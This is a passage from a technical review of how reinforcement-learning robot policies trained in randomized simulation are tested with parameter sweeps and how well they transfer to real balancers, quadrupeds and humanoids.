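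The hopper's physical settings also limit what the sweep can show about real machines. Its mean ground friction of 2.0 is more than three times the 0.6 that Singh fitted to ANYmal's recorded motion, and its mean armature of 1.0 is fifty times Singh's value. A policy could depend on that much grip or joint inertia even if MuJoCo calculated every step perfectly. Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested whether EPOpt could adapt to an unfamiliar robot, using another simulated hopper. EPOpt needed only 11 episodes on it to find a good policy, but the test could not reveal errors that both simulated robots shared.

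### Four parameters on a two-legged walker

Kim and Sreenath ran a more recent version of this test, mainly on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. They swept mass, inertia, friction and motor torque separately, from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal in steps of 0.1, with five random seeds at each setting. They counted values from 0.8 to 1.2 as within the training range.

The sweeps compared existing training methods with their own, RAPO (robust adversarial policy optimization). Part of RAPO gives harder simulated worlds more weight in training. If h is the future reward the policy can expect in world k, and ρ is that world's original weight, the new weight is

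w(k) = ρ(k)·exp(−β·h(k)) / Σⱼ ρ(j)·exp(−β·h(j))

Suppose three equally weighted worlds have expected rewards of 10, 8 and 4. Each keeps a third of the weight when β = 0, but when β = 0.5 the weights become 4%, 11% and 84%. EPOpt would drop the easier worlds from an update, whereas RAPO gives them a little weight. A second part of RAPO prepares the policy for unlucky outcomes within each world.

On Walker2d, a policy trained with plain PPO did well near the nominal values but collapsed outside the training range. Domain randomization slowed the decline but did not prevent it. RAPO stayed close to plain PPO inside the range and lost only a modest amount of return at the extremes. EPOpt was conservative, although its inventors had reported only a small loss of performance on the hopper. The researchers repeated the sweeps on three other simulated robots, including a hopper, which was the most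 sensitive of the group. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* that policies trained on recorded data can also be fragile when the dynamics are changed during evaluation.

Kim and Sreenath don't say which of the four parameters did the most damage, and equal percentage changes would not rank them fairly. Dividing the equation of motion by the torque scale shows that, if damping is small, halving the motor torque has nearly the same effect as doubling all the masses and inertias. Since the mass sweep stops at 1.5, the torque sweep includes a harder test than any in the mass sweep. A larger drop at half torque would not by itself show that the policy is more sensitive to its motors than to its weight.

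Friction is the only parameter whose effect the researchers describe in detail. Above the nominal value, the curves are flat on all four robots, which the researchers attribute to the frictional force staying the same. This would happen if the feet already gripped at the nominal value, because raising the friction limit has no effect on a foot that never reaches it. But each robot should need a different amount of friction to grip, so it would be a coincidence if every curve flattened right at the nominal value. The same pattern would appear if the simulator used the smaller of the two surfaces' friction coefficients and the test changed only one surface. Logging the friction coefficient used at each contact would show which explanation is right.

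The curves also contain small reversals, such as a RAPO policy that scored better at 0.5 times the nominal inertia than at 0.6. Kim and Sreenath attribute these to the extra weight on difficult worlds, but with five seeds per setting, they could also be due to chance.

They also tested a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) carrying a load on a cable. The hardest condition combined a heavier load, a longer cable and stronger random disturbances than those in training. Plain PPO crashed in 40% of episodes and RAPO in none, but zero crashes in 20 episodes is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 16%. Because several conditions changed at once, the crashes can't be traced to any one of them.

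## The ball balancer and cart-pole: friction and delay sweeps checked on hardware

The hopper and walker sweeps were run only in simulation, so they could not show whether a policy with a wide profile would work on a real robot. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, swept policies on two simulated balancing machines and then ran the policies on the physical machines. They also proposed a training method, SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), which estimates how much performance a policy loses by training on a limited sample of simulated worlds and uses that estimate to decide when to stop training.

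### Two balancing machines

Both machines are laboratory equipment made by Quanser. In the ball balancer, two motors tilt a plate. The policy reads eight numbers (the motor angles, the ball's position on the plate, and the speeds of each) and sets the two motor voltages to bring the ball to the center and keep it there. The cart-pole is a cart that moves on a rail and has a pole hinged to it. Its policy reads the cart's position, the pole's angle and both speeds, and sets the voltage of the cart's motor to keep the pole upright.

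Muratore and colleagues derived equations of motion for each machine instead of using a general-purpose physics engine, and integrated them in steps of 2 milliseconds. The simulated ball can only roll, so it can't sink into the plate and shoot back out as the soft robots' cells did. But every simulated world lacks any real effect that the equations leave out.

The researchers compared policies trained with plain PPO, EPOpt and SPOTA. The PPO policies trained only at the nominal parameter values. EPOpt and SPOTA drew new values at random during training, varying 21 parameters on the ball balancer and 13 on the cart-pole. EPOpt based its updates on the worst fifth of rollouts. All the policies trained with artificial sensor noise.

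### Four sweeps

Each sweep varied one parameter, with 360 rollouts per setting and the same starting states for every policy. The standard error of the mean return is therefore about a nineteenth of the standard deviation across rollouts. On the ball balancer, the researchers varied the ball's mass and its viscous friction, which grows with the ball's speed. On the cart-pole, they varied the action delay and the radius of the motor pinion, the small gear that moves the cart along the rail.

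The plain PPO policies kept their performance over a narrower range of ball mass, viscous friction and delay than the SPOTA and EPOpt policies. Pinion radius made no difference to the performance of any policy. EPOpt had a somewhat lower return at the nominal values but better results in difficult settings such as low friction, where the ball is harder to stop.

The mass and friction sweeps are less independent than they look. If the plate is at a fixed tilt, the simulator's equations reduce to

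acceleration = (5/7)·[ g·sin(tilt) − (c/m)·v ]

where c is the viscous friction coefficient, m the ball's mass and v its speed. The factor 5/7 appears because part of the motion goes into spinning the ball. Mass enters only through c/m, and the same is true when the plate is moving. Halving the mass therefore has exactly the same effect as doubling the friction, and a policy that is sensitive to one must be sensitive to the other.

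This also resolves an apparent conflict with other results. Treede, in *Learning Robust Control Policies from Simulations with Perturbed Parameters*, found that ball mass had almost no effect on a similar simulated task, and Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, give the mass of an ideal rolling ball as an example of a parameter with no influence. Mass canceled out in Treede's simulation because friction was proportional to the ball's weight, but it doesn't cancel on the ball balancer, where viscous friction doesn't depend on weight.

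Viscous friction in training ranged from 0.00125 to 0.05, a 40-fold range. At the high end, drag slows a 5-gram ball on a level plate to 37% of its initial speed in 0.14 seconds. At the low end, this takes 5.6 seconds. The training of a policy at one value in between would include no balls that stop almost at once or hardly slow down.

On the cart-pole, the training range for delay ran from zero to ten steps, or 20 milliseconds. Because the pole is only about 18 centimeters long, its lean grows by about 20% in that time, by the simulator's equations. Pinion radius changes how much force the cart gets per volt. The policy corrects its command 500 times a second, so it can probably make up for a somewhat weaker or stronger push, although Muratore and colleagues don't test this explanation.

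### Results on the real machines

For each trial on the real ball balancer, a separate controller moved the ball to one of eight points the same distance from the center, and the policy then ran for four seconds. Each policy ran five times from each point, for a total of 40 rollouts. On the cart-pole, another controller first swung the pole up, and the policy then ran for eight seconds. Each policy had 10 rollouts.

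The policies trained only at nominal values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they succeeded in 2 of 40 trials on the ball balancer and none of 10 on the cart-pole. The policies trained with random parameters worked in most cases. Allowing for chance, the nominal policies' true success rate is unlikely to exceed about 17% on the ball balancer or 28% on the cart-pole. These limits don't account for variation between training runs.

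The policies with narrow profiles in the sweeps failed on hardware, and those with wide profiles mostly worked. This is evidence that a sweep can help predict success on a real machine, but it comes from three training methods on two machines. The results also don't show what caused the failures. The sweeps covered only two of the 21 parameters that varied in training on the ball balancer, and a policy with a narrow friction profile may be just as sensitive to a parameter that nobody swept.

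Muratore and colleagues suggest viscous friction as one possible reason for the failures on the ball balancer. To test this, they describe training several policies, each at a different fixed friction value, and trying them on the machine. If all of them failed, the next parameter would be tested the same way. They did not run the test because it could quickly take too much time. If friction was the cause, the failures were ordinary brittleness, because a real plate could have the friction the policy was trained with.

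The cart-pole results point to a different limit of the method, which is that a sweep can only test effects the simulator includes. Every policy, including those trained with random parameters, had a larger gap between simulated and real performance on the cart-pole than on the ball balancer. The researchers blame effects missing from their equations, such as heavy wear on the plastic pinion. Varying the pinion's radius in simulation had barely changed performance, but the simulator had no setting for wear.

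### Why training overstates performance

Domain randomization aims for a policy with a high average return over all the worlds that the parameter distribution allows. In the notation used earlier, this average is J(π) = E[J(π, p)]. A training run can only use a finite number of worlds, so it maximizes a sample average instead:

Ĵₙ(π) = (1/n)·Σ J(π, pᵢ)

Muratore and colleagues define the *simulation optimization bias* as

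b = E[ max Ĵₙ(π) ] − max J(π)

The first term is the return of the best policy for n sampled worlds, measured in those same worlds and averaged over all possible samples. The second term is the best average return that any policy could achieve over the whole distribution.

The bias can't be negative. Let π* be the policy with the best average over the whole distribution. It is one of the policies available to the optimizer, so in every sample

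max Ĵₙ(π) ≥ Ĵₙ(π*)

Averaged over samples, the right side equals J(π*), because a sample average is an unbiased estimate for a policy chosen in advance. The left side must therefore average at least J(π*), the second term of the bias. An individual sample can still give a pessimistic score if it contains unusually hard worlds.

More worlds reduce the bias. A policy's average score over n+1 worlds equals the mean of its n+1 average scores with one world left out each time. A single policy can't score higher across these smaller samples than the best policy for each one, so the expected best score falls or stays the same as n grows.

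The researchers illustrate the bias with a passenger in a catapult who wants to fly as low as possible but does not know which planet the catapult is on. The only choice is the extension x of the catapult's spring. The height of the flight is

height = k·(x − x₀)² / (2·m·g)

where m is 1 kilogram and the other values depend on the planet:

| Planet | Probability | Gravity g (m/s²) | Spring stiffness k (N/m) | Pre-extension x₀ (m) |
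|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 0.3 | 3.71 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 8.87 | 3,000 | 1.5 |

With these numbers, the height is 134.8·(x − 0.5)² on Mars and 169.1·(x − 1.5)² on Venus. The best compromise is an extension of 1.245 meters, which gives an expected height of 30.1 meters.

Now suppose the optimizer is given only one sampled planet. It picks that planet's value of x₀ and predicts a height of zero, so the bias is 30.1 meters. The real expected height is 118 meters if the sample was Mars and 40 meters if it was Venus. With two samples, there is a 42% chance of drawing both planets, in which case the best predicted average is 37.5 meters. Otherwise the prediction is zero. The average prediction is therefore 15.8 meters, and the bias drops to 14.4 meters. With 30 samples, Muratore and colleagues put the bias at 0.911 meters.

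### Estimating the optimality gap

The bias describes a training procedure. To judge an individual policy πᶜ, the researchers use the *optimality gap*, the difference between the best possible average return and the policy's own:

G(πᶜ) = max J(π) − J(πᶜ)

Computing it exactly would require infinitely many worlds. A sample gives the estimate

Ĝₙ(πᶜ) = max Ĵₙ(π) − Ĵₙ(πᶜ)

If the candidate policy did not train on the sampled worlds, the expected estimate is G(πᶜ) + b, which is too high by the simulation optimization bias b. Neither the gap G(πᶜ) nor the bias can be negative, so if the expected estimate is small, both are small.

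A gap can also come from poor optimization. In the catapult example, the researchers imitated an imperfect optimizer by adding a random error to the extension, with a standard deviation of 0.15 meters. With 30 samples, the true gap was about 4.23 meters and the estimated gap about 4.97 meters. The random error alone would account for about 3.6 meters on average, so most of the true gap did not depend on the number of samples.

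SPOTA applies the estimate to robot policies in six steps:

1. Draw a set of simulated worlds, five in the first round, and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw new worlds and train a reference policy on them, starting from the candidate's weights. Do this 20 times. In the first round, each reference trains on one world.
3. Run the candidate and each reference in that reference's worlds, with the same starting states and sensor noise for both. Subtract the candidate's mean return from the reference's. The means come from 120 rollouts on the ball balancer and 50 on the cart-pole.
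4. If a reference does worse than the candidate, look for another reference that does better in the same world. If there is none, record a gap of zero.
5. Pool the differences and calculate an upper confidence bound with the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random with replacement to see how much the mean varies.
6. Accept the candidate if the bound is at or below a chosen threshold, which was 50 for the ball balancer and 60 for the cart-pole. Otherwise, begin another round with more worlds.

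The bound in step 5 is

U = 2·Ḡ − Q

where Ḡ is the mean of the original differences and Q is the 5th percentile of the means from 1,000 redrawn datasets. If Ḡ were 40 and Q were 33, for instance, the bound would be 47. The SPOTA policies in the sweeps had final bounds of 46.42 on the ball balancer and 55.14 on the cart-pole. The reward is at most 1 per step, and with the discount factor of 0.999 a perfect training episode would score about 865 and 918. The bounds are then about 5% and 6% of the maximum.

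The calculation bounds the policy's average loss, so the loss in an individual world could be much larger. Muratore and colleagues instead describe the bound as a limit, with about 95% confidence, on the loss in a new world from the same distribution. The bound may also be too low, because the bootstrap treats the differences as independent even though, after the first round, several come from the same reference policy.

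The researchers consider the quality of the reference policies the most notable limitation. PPO may fail to find a good policy for a world, and a weak reference makes the candidate look better than it is. Where the equations are known and the reward has a suitable form, a controller from classical control theory could serve as the reference instead. The estimate also takes a lot of computation, since each round trains 21 policies and 80% of the sampled worlds are used for the references.

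In return, SPOTA has an explicit rule for deciding when a policy is ready. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) reports that engineers still usually choose a policy in a largely ad hoc way, by trying those with high training rewards on the robot and keeping one that works.

Theoretical guarantees are harder to obtain. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which also tries to move a cart-pole policy from randomized simulation to hardware, notes that the known bounds on the gap between simulation and reality require a finite set of actions, while motor commands can take any value in a range. For linear systems with quadratic costs, a much simpler case with continuous actions, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that randomization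 with a well-chosen sampling distribution reduces excess cost at the best possible rate as data accumulate. With little data, designing for the worst case works better.

### What the gap adds to a sweep

If the return drops in a sweep, the policy may depend on the old setting, or the new setting may make the task harder. Suppose a policy's return falls from 800 to 500 when friction is lowered. If a second policy, trained at low friction, scores only 520, the task has become harder. If it scores 780, the original policy depended on the old friction. Muratore and colleagues point out that their gap can't be read from the sweep curves, which don't include the second policy.

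Treede's thesis includes this comparison in its sweeps. In a simulation of a robot arm balancing a ball on a plate, Treede trained one policy at the nominal values and two more for each parameter, at the lowest and highest values of its range. Each test used 30 starting positions. When rolling friction was close to zero, only the policy trained at zero succeeded, so the task was possible and the nominal policy failed because of its training. At high rolling friction, even the best policy, which was trained at the maximum, got only within about 0.15 meters of the target, so the nominal policy probably did worse there partly because the task was harder.

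SPOTA's single number can't show this detail because it averages over worlds in which all the parameters change together. To measure the gap for friction alone, a tester would have to train reference policies at several friction values while keeping every other parameter at its nominal value.

Comparing two policies only under randomized parameters does not show whether the lower-scoring one is sensitive to the changes or worse everywhere. *GzDRL* (2026) reports such a comparison for a simulated drone that balances an inverted pendulum. One policy was trained with fixed parameters, and the other with mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 randomized episodes, the fixed-parameter policy had a mean return of 440 and the randomized one 643. The fixed-parameter policy's average return during training was 428, but that figure may include random exploration, so it is a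 poor baseline. Testing both policies at the nominal values would help, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends doing so alongside tests with parameter settings and delays held out of training.

### Errors that every simulated world shares

The optimality gap can't reveal an error present in every sampled simulator. If the error gives both the candidate and the references an extra 100 points, the difference between them stays the same. With enough samples, the simulation optimization bias can approach zero while the simulator is still wrong, because the bias measures overfitting to the sampled simulators rather than their mismatch with reality.

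Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the real machine lies within the range of simulated ones, which nobody can guarantee. For example, their cart-pole policy passed SPOTA's threshold with a bound of 55.14, but none of the simulators had a worn pinion, so the bound could not reflect the effect of one.

Treede found a possible error of this kind while comparing two physics engines, Bullet and Vortex. When a ball rolled across a level plate, Vortex slowed it at a steady 1.25 m/s². In Bullet, the deceleration kept jumping between 1.25 m/s² and zero, as if rolling friction were switching on and off. The same errors appeared on every rerun and affected a range of ball sizes, including the nominal radius of 0.1 meters. Treede could not rule out a fault in the software connecting Bullet to the rest of the system.

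Even so, 29 of 30 training runs in Bullet produced policies that solved the task. Treede did not test whether these policies used the missing friction. If a team trained only in Bullet and never varied the ball's radius, the fault could appear in every simulated world, and the references could use it just as the candidate could. Varying the radius might expose the fault, since Bullet's results looked normal for larger balls. Treede avoided the fault by using only Vortex for the remaining experiments.

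Real data offer a more general solution. Kadian and colleagues proposed measuring the correlation between policies' simulated and real scores, according to a 2021 review by Muratore and colleagues. A correlation near zero suggests that the policies are exploiting the simulator. The method in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) trains a policy under one set of parameter ranges, runs it on the robot, and uses the real return to choose the next ranges. The researchers used 700 real rollouts in their comparisons on a swinging pendulum and a robot arm that catches a ball in a cup. This approach can find better values for the simulator's existing parameters, but it can't add missing ones.

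The more recent *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) keeps SPOTA's paired comparisons but matches each real trial with a simulated trial of the same task instance. The average difference between them corrects the results of a much larger set of simulated trials. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 40 matched pairs, it succeeds in 78% of the simulated trials but only 55% of the real ones. Subtracting the difference of 23 points gives an estimated real success rate of 57%. An error shared by every simulator would show up in this correction. But if simulation and reality differ too much, the simulated trials add nothing to the real ones.

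*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) searches for policies that exploit a learned simulator. It treats training as a game in which one side improves the simulator and the other looks for the policy that benefits most from the simulator's errors. That search is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step, as measured by a function that predicts future reward. The policies it finds show where to collect more data. In experiments, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter most to policies.

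## Walking robots: testing after randomized training

Domain randomization is the most common way to prepare a walking policy for a real robot. Training then already includes many of the friction and delay values used in a perturbation test, so a good score at those values may show only that training worked. The ball balancer and cart-pole policies were trained at fixed values, so each new friction or delay in the sweep was outside their training.

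### An average in training, a curve in testing

Domain randomization trains a policy to maximize its average return over the randomized worlds. A perturbation test, run after training, measures the policy's return separately at each parameter value.

A policy's average success rate doesn't show how its success varies with friction. Suppose training uses five floor frictions equally often. One policy succeeds in 80% of rollouts on every floor, while another always succeeds on four floors and always falls on the most slippery one. Both average 80%, so training to maximize average success favors neither, but a sweep shows the difference because it measures success at each friction separately.

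Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove that the policy with the best average return across randomized simulators can also do well on the real robot. In the worst case, the gap between its return over H steps and that of the best policy for the real world grows in proportion to H. For a finite set of simulators, the gap grows only roughly as √H, so it is about 10 times as large for a run 100 times as long. It grows more slowly still if the simulators are easy to tell apart. The policy needs memory to achieve these results, because it must identify which world it is in from recent motion. The proof also assumes that the real world is one of the randomized simulators.

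A test confined to the training ranges cannot check that last assumption. Its average score estimates the same quantity that training maximized. Fresh draws from the ranges can reveal simulation optimization bias, which is overfitting to the particular worlds sampled in training, but not problems that occur only outside the ranges. A parameter that was fixed during training needs its own sweep, because the policy may depend on the fixed value. EPOpt's hopper tolerated changes in a mass that its training never varied, but the training didn't guarantee this.

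### A biped that walked on its knees

A policy may still behave badly in a test condition that its training range included. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, trained policies for TRON 1, a two-legged, point-footed robot that weighs about 19 kilograms. One policy trained on a narrow range, with payloads from −1 to 3 kilograms and friction from 0.4 to 1.2. Another trained on a wide range, with payloads up to 20 kilograms and friction from 0.05 to 1.5.

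The researchers then tested the policies in MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one used in training, with either a 15-kilogram payload or a floor friction of 0.25. Each test lasted 1,000 seconds, and the robot received a new speed command every 10 seconds. The score was the share of these 10-second segments that the robot completed without failure. The narrow-range policy scored 3% with the payload and 54% on the slippery floor. The wide-range policy scored 0% in both tests, although its training had covered both conditions.

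The wide-range policy had kept its balance. Under the payload it walked on its knees, which lowers the center of mass, and it crouched similarly on the slippery floor. Dai and colleagues counted this as failure because the task was to walk upright. Their reward penalized kneeling only lightly. It gave up to 1.5 points per step for following the commanded speed, and subtracted 0.25 for each body part other than a foot that touched the ground and 0.09 for sagging by 30 centimeters. Kneeling works for many payloads and floors, so it may well have been the best compromise over such a wide range.

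A real robot can also kneel, so this was not a simulator exploit. But the wide-range policy could have looked excellent in a sweep that counted only falls.

The researchers trained a third policy at a single payload and friction, both estimated from recorded motion. It scored 96% with the payload and 0% on the slippery floor, where they had estimated the friction as 0.89 instead of 0.25. The narrow-range policy failed every trial on the real robot under both conditions. The team's method adapts a learned simulator to about 30 minutes of real data and continues training the policy inside it. The resulting policy succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on an oiled surface. They report no hardware trials of the wide-range policy.

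### A quadruped that walked without randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) questioned whether walking policies need randomization. They used Unitree's four-legged Laikago robot. Peng and colleagues had earlier found, also with a Laikago, that even policies trained with randomization did not transfer from simulation until the team adapted them on the robot.

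Xie and colleagues gave the policy a rough reference gait and let it adjust the target angle of each joint. A simple controller then turned the targets into torques:

torque = k_p·(target angle − actual angle) − k_d·(joint speed)

The proportional gain, k_p, sets how stiffly the motor pulls toward its target. The default was a soft gain of 40. The researchers trained three policies for trotting and three for pacing, all with fixed physics.

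For each policy, the researchers increased one disturbance until the robot could no longer stay balanced for more than 10 seconds. This located the policy's limit for that disturbance but did not record a full sensitivity profile. The disturbances were extra mass on the body, a lower motor gain, added delay, a constant sideways push lasting 5 seconds, and slopes. A robot that ignored its speed command could still pass. The researchers did not document tests of floor friction because they had not found it to be a significant problem for transfer.

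In simulation, the trotting policies could carry 9 extra kilograms on average and the pacing policies 20. Both tolerated 17 milliseconds of delay. These limits far exceed the simulator's likely errors, since the manufacturer's figure for the body mass is typically within 5% and the real system's delay typically under 4 milliseconds. The sweep therefore suggested that neither parameter needed randomization.

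The policies walked on the real robot without further training. To avoid damage, the researchers measured the real limits of only one policy per gait. The trotting policy's limits of 10 kilograms of extra mass and 16 milliseconds of delay were close to those in simulation. The pacing policy could carry only 8 kilograms, compared with 20 in simulation. Both policies could climb slopes of only 4 degrees on the real robot, compared with 11 for trotting and 13 for pacing in simulation.

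To find out why the earlier project had needed more than randomization, Xie and colleagues copied two of its design choices. They trained pacing policies without a measurement of the body's velocity, and trotting policies with a stiff motor gain of 160. They trained each design with and without randomization of four parameters:

- mass, from 0.8 to 1.2 times the default
- inertia, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the default
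- motor gain, up to 20 above or below the default
- delay, from 0 to 20 milliseconds

The limits below are means over three policies, with standard deviations. A lower motor gain limit is better because it means the policy could cope with weaker motors.

| Policy | Extra mass (kg) | Lowest gain | Delay (ms) | Push (N) | Slope up / down (degrees) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, default | 20 ± 3 | 23 ± 1 | 17 ± 1 | 43 ± 2 | 13 / 11 | success |
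| Pace, no velocity | 18 ± 0 | 24 ± 2 | 12 ± 2 | 22 ± 0 | 4 / 7 | failure |
| Pace, no velocity, randomized | 9 ± 4 | 30 ± 2 | 38 ± 2 | 13 ± 5 | 4 / 9 | failure |
| Trot, default | 9 ± 3 | 27 ± 2 | 17 ± 1 | 50 ± 7 | 11 / 6 | success |
| Trot, stiff gain | 18 ± 12 | not given | 17 ± 4 | 18 ± 6 | 10 / 5 | failure |
| Trot, stiff gain, randomized | 8 ± 1 | not given | 41 ± 1 | 12 ± 8 | 12 / 1 | failure |

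Randomization mostly failed to help, even for the parameters it varied. The pacing policies without velocity feedback could carry 18 extra kilograms when trained at a fixed mass, but only 9 when training varied the mass. Delay was the clear exception, as the longest delay the policies tolerated rose from 12 to 38 milliseconds in one design and from 17 to 41 in the other. Both new limits were about twice the longest delay in training.

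None of the altered policies worked on the real robot. The stiff-gain policies with randomization failed even though they tolerated 41 milliseconds of delay, while the default trotting policies succeeded with a tolerance of only 17 milliseconds. The extra tolerance was of little use because the real delay was under 4 milliseconds. Tolerating a wide range of values for a parameter is evidence that a policy is ready for the real robot only if that parameter differs between the simulator and the robot.

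Without velocity feedback, the robot couldn't control its sideways drift and often fell over sideways. With the stiff gain, it was sensitive to exactly when a foot touched the ground, and it sometimes kicked a foot backward because the policy moved the leg as if the foot had already landed. If a joint is 0.1 radians from its target, a gain of 40 adds 4 newton-meters of torque and a gain of 160 adds 16, so the same timing error produces a much harder kick at the higher gain.

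The sideways push is the only measurement in the table that separates the designs that worked on hardware from those that failed. The two that worked withstood at least 43 newtons on average, and the four that failed withstood at most 22. With only six designs, this could be a coincidence. Training against pushes also wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. When Xie and colleagues tried that with the pacing policies that lacked velocity feedback, the policies still failed on the robot in a similar way.

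The researchers also trained a policy with only the delay randomized. It tolerated a delay of 32 milliseconds both in simulation and on the real robot, compared with 17 for policies trained without randomization. When they applied the full randomization to the default trotting design, its top speed dropped from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second. They conclude that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings, and recommend applying it only to parameters that tests identify as important. Their evidence that randomization reduces robustness is narrower, because the table gives limits for both randomized and fixed training only for the two designs that failed on hardware.

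### Limits and delays on other quadrupeds

Simulation scores can also rank randomized policies in the wrong order. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) trained several policies for the Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, on rough terrain with the same domain randomization. One policy was trained with a penalty on mechanical power and learned an energy-efficient trot. Another, trained without the penalty, learned an energetic bounding gait. In simulation, the bounding policy climbed more difficult terrain and followed speed commands slightly better, with an error of 0.17 meters per second instead of 0.19. But the trotting policy transferred better to the real robot.

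A third policy was trained without the constraints that kept the other two within limits on joint torque, joint speed and posture. On average, it broke one of these limits in 53% of control steps, whereas the trotting policy broke each limit in at most 0.5% of steps. Kordos and colleagues say the third policy learned to exploit the simulator, and domain randomization did not prevent this. Measuring how often the policy broke the limits exposed the problem without any change to the physics.

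*Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) tests how added delay affects two policies, one with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and one without memory. Both had trained with a 76-millisecond delay in their joint measurements. With a further 320 milliseconds of delay, the recurrent policy's thigh command still swung by 0.49 radians, while the other policy's swing shrank to 0.16 radians.

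This test was open-loop, which weakens its apparent support for the importance of memory in Chen and colleagues' theory. The policies received observations from their training environments, and their new actions did not affect what they observed next. A recurrent network can keep up a steady rhythm while making little use of its sensor readings. If a robot has begun to tip over, keeping that rhythm could make it fall.

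### A humanoid with springs in its joints

The quadruped tests varied settings that a simulator normally offers. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) instead tested walking policies under an effect that the training simulator never modeled. Their robot, TOCABI, is 180 centimeters tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. Its motors drive the joints through 100:1 gears, which make joint torque harder to predict.

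Their argument starts from the equation of motion, M·a + c = τ + F. Suppose that randomization changes the four terms by ΔM, Δc, Δτ and ΔF. Moving the changes to the right-hand side gives

M·a + c = τ + F + δ

δ = Δτ + ΔF − ΔM·a − Δc

where M, c, τ and F now have their nominal form. Randomizing the parameters is therefore equivalent to leaving the robot alone and adding an extra torque δ. The simulator's equations limit the forms that δ can take. Extra joint damping, for example, adds a torque of −b·v. A spring that pulls a joint toward a fixed angle q₀ adds −k·(q − q₀), and no choice of mass, damping or floor friction produces that torque at every joint.

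The researchers compared three training methods. The first, ordinary domain randomization, varied floor friction, link masses and motor inertia by up to 40% either way, and added up to 2.9 newton-meter-seconds per radian of joint damping. It also varied the centers of mass and motor strength, added sensor noise and pushed the robot at random.

The second method was random force injection, which adds random offsets and noise to the joint torques regardless of what the robot is doing. In this comparison, it also varied motor strength by up to 20%.

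The third method, the researchers' own, uses a small neural network to generate the extra torque. The program gives the network random weights at the start of each episode and never trains it. Its inputs include the joint angles, speeds and contacts, so the torque changes with the robot's motion. The torque might act somewhat like a spring in one episode and like uneven friction in another. The network has no constant terms, so an input of zero gives a torque of zero. The torque can reach 50 newton-meters at each joint. Half of the simulated robots train without it so that the policy can still learn a normal gait.

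All three methods also included random delays of up to 10 milliseconds. Force injection alone doesn't reproduce a late response, so *HiLo* (2025), an earlier humanoid project, also combined it with random delays.

Cha and colleagues trained the policies in a simulator called Isaac Gym, then tested them in MuJoCo with a command to walk forward at 0.8 meters per second. These are the average speeds, in meters per second:

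| Test | Domain randomization | Force injection | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Maximum joint damping and friction | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Springs in the joints | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

In the last test, the researchers gave each joint a stiffness of 250 newton-meters per radian, which pulled it toward its position in the robot's starting pose. Two of the policies trained with domain randomization collapsed, and another averaged 0.00 meters per second. The force-injection policies kept stepping but hardly moved forward.

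The damping test shows that a policy can also do badly within its training range. The policy trained with domain randomization lost 60% of its nominal speed at maximum damping, although its training range extended to that value. Optimizing for average performance can leave a policy weak at the edge of the range, because only about one in ten evenly drawn values falls in the top tenth.

The zero in the stiffness test is less clear-cut than it looks, because the spring was a much larger disturbance than the damping. At a joint speed of 3 radians per second, the maximum damping resists with less than 9 newton-meters. The spring resists with 50 newton-meters when a joint moves only 0.2 radians from its starting angle, and a walking robot's knees move further than that. The policies may have failed because the effect was new, because it was strong, or both. Testing stiffnesses from zero to 250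 would have shown how much stiffness each policy could tolerate.

The spring is also only a rough stand-in for the flexibility of real gears. It pulls the leg back toward a standing pose, whereas the flexible part of a real drive sits between the motor and the joint and makes the joint lag slightly behind the motor. A policy that fails this test depends on joints that move freely, as TOCABI's joints presumably do.

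The nominal result also conflicts with a separate test at nominal settings and the same commanded speed. In that test, Cha and colleagues report a root-mean-square speed error of 0.20 meters per second for domain randomization, but an average speed of 0.42 implies an error of at least 0.38. The two tests can't have measured the same behavior under the same conditions, and the researchers don't explain the difference. If the baseline was unusually weak in the test where it averaged 0.42, its fall to zero is weaker evidence about randomization.

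### What a test within the training ranges missed

Cha and colleagues also tested 2,048 simulated robots per method in Isaac Gym, first within the ranges used for domain randomization and then with those ranges extended by 10%. The robots had to walk for 20 seconds at 0.4 meters per second. Robots trained with domain randomization succeeded in 94.1% of episodes with the original ranges and 89.5% with the extended ones. The success rates were 82.3% and 77.9% for force injection, and 99.7% and 98.4% for the random network.

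Force injection did better than domain randomization in every MuJoCo test in the table, but a tester who saw only the in-range scores would choose domain randomization. The in-range test favored that method because it stayed in the training simulator and used the same parameters used in domain randomization training. The random network did best even though it never trained on most of these parameters, which shows that good performance within a range doesn't require training on it.

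The drop outside the ranges is too large to be chance with so many episodes. The random network still scored high there, so the task was possible and the randomized policy's extra failures came from its training. However, the ranges were extended only slightly, and the extended friction range is unclear. The paper gives 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal in one place, which lies inside the training range, and 0.4 to 1.85 in another.

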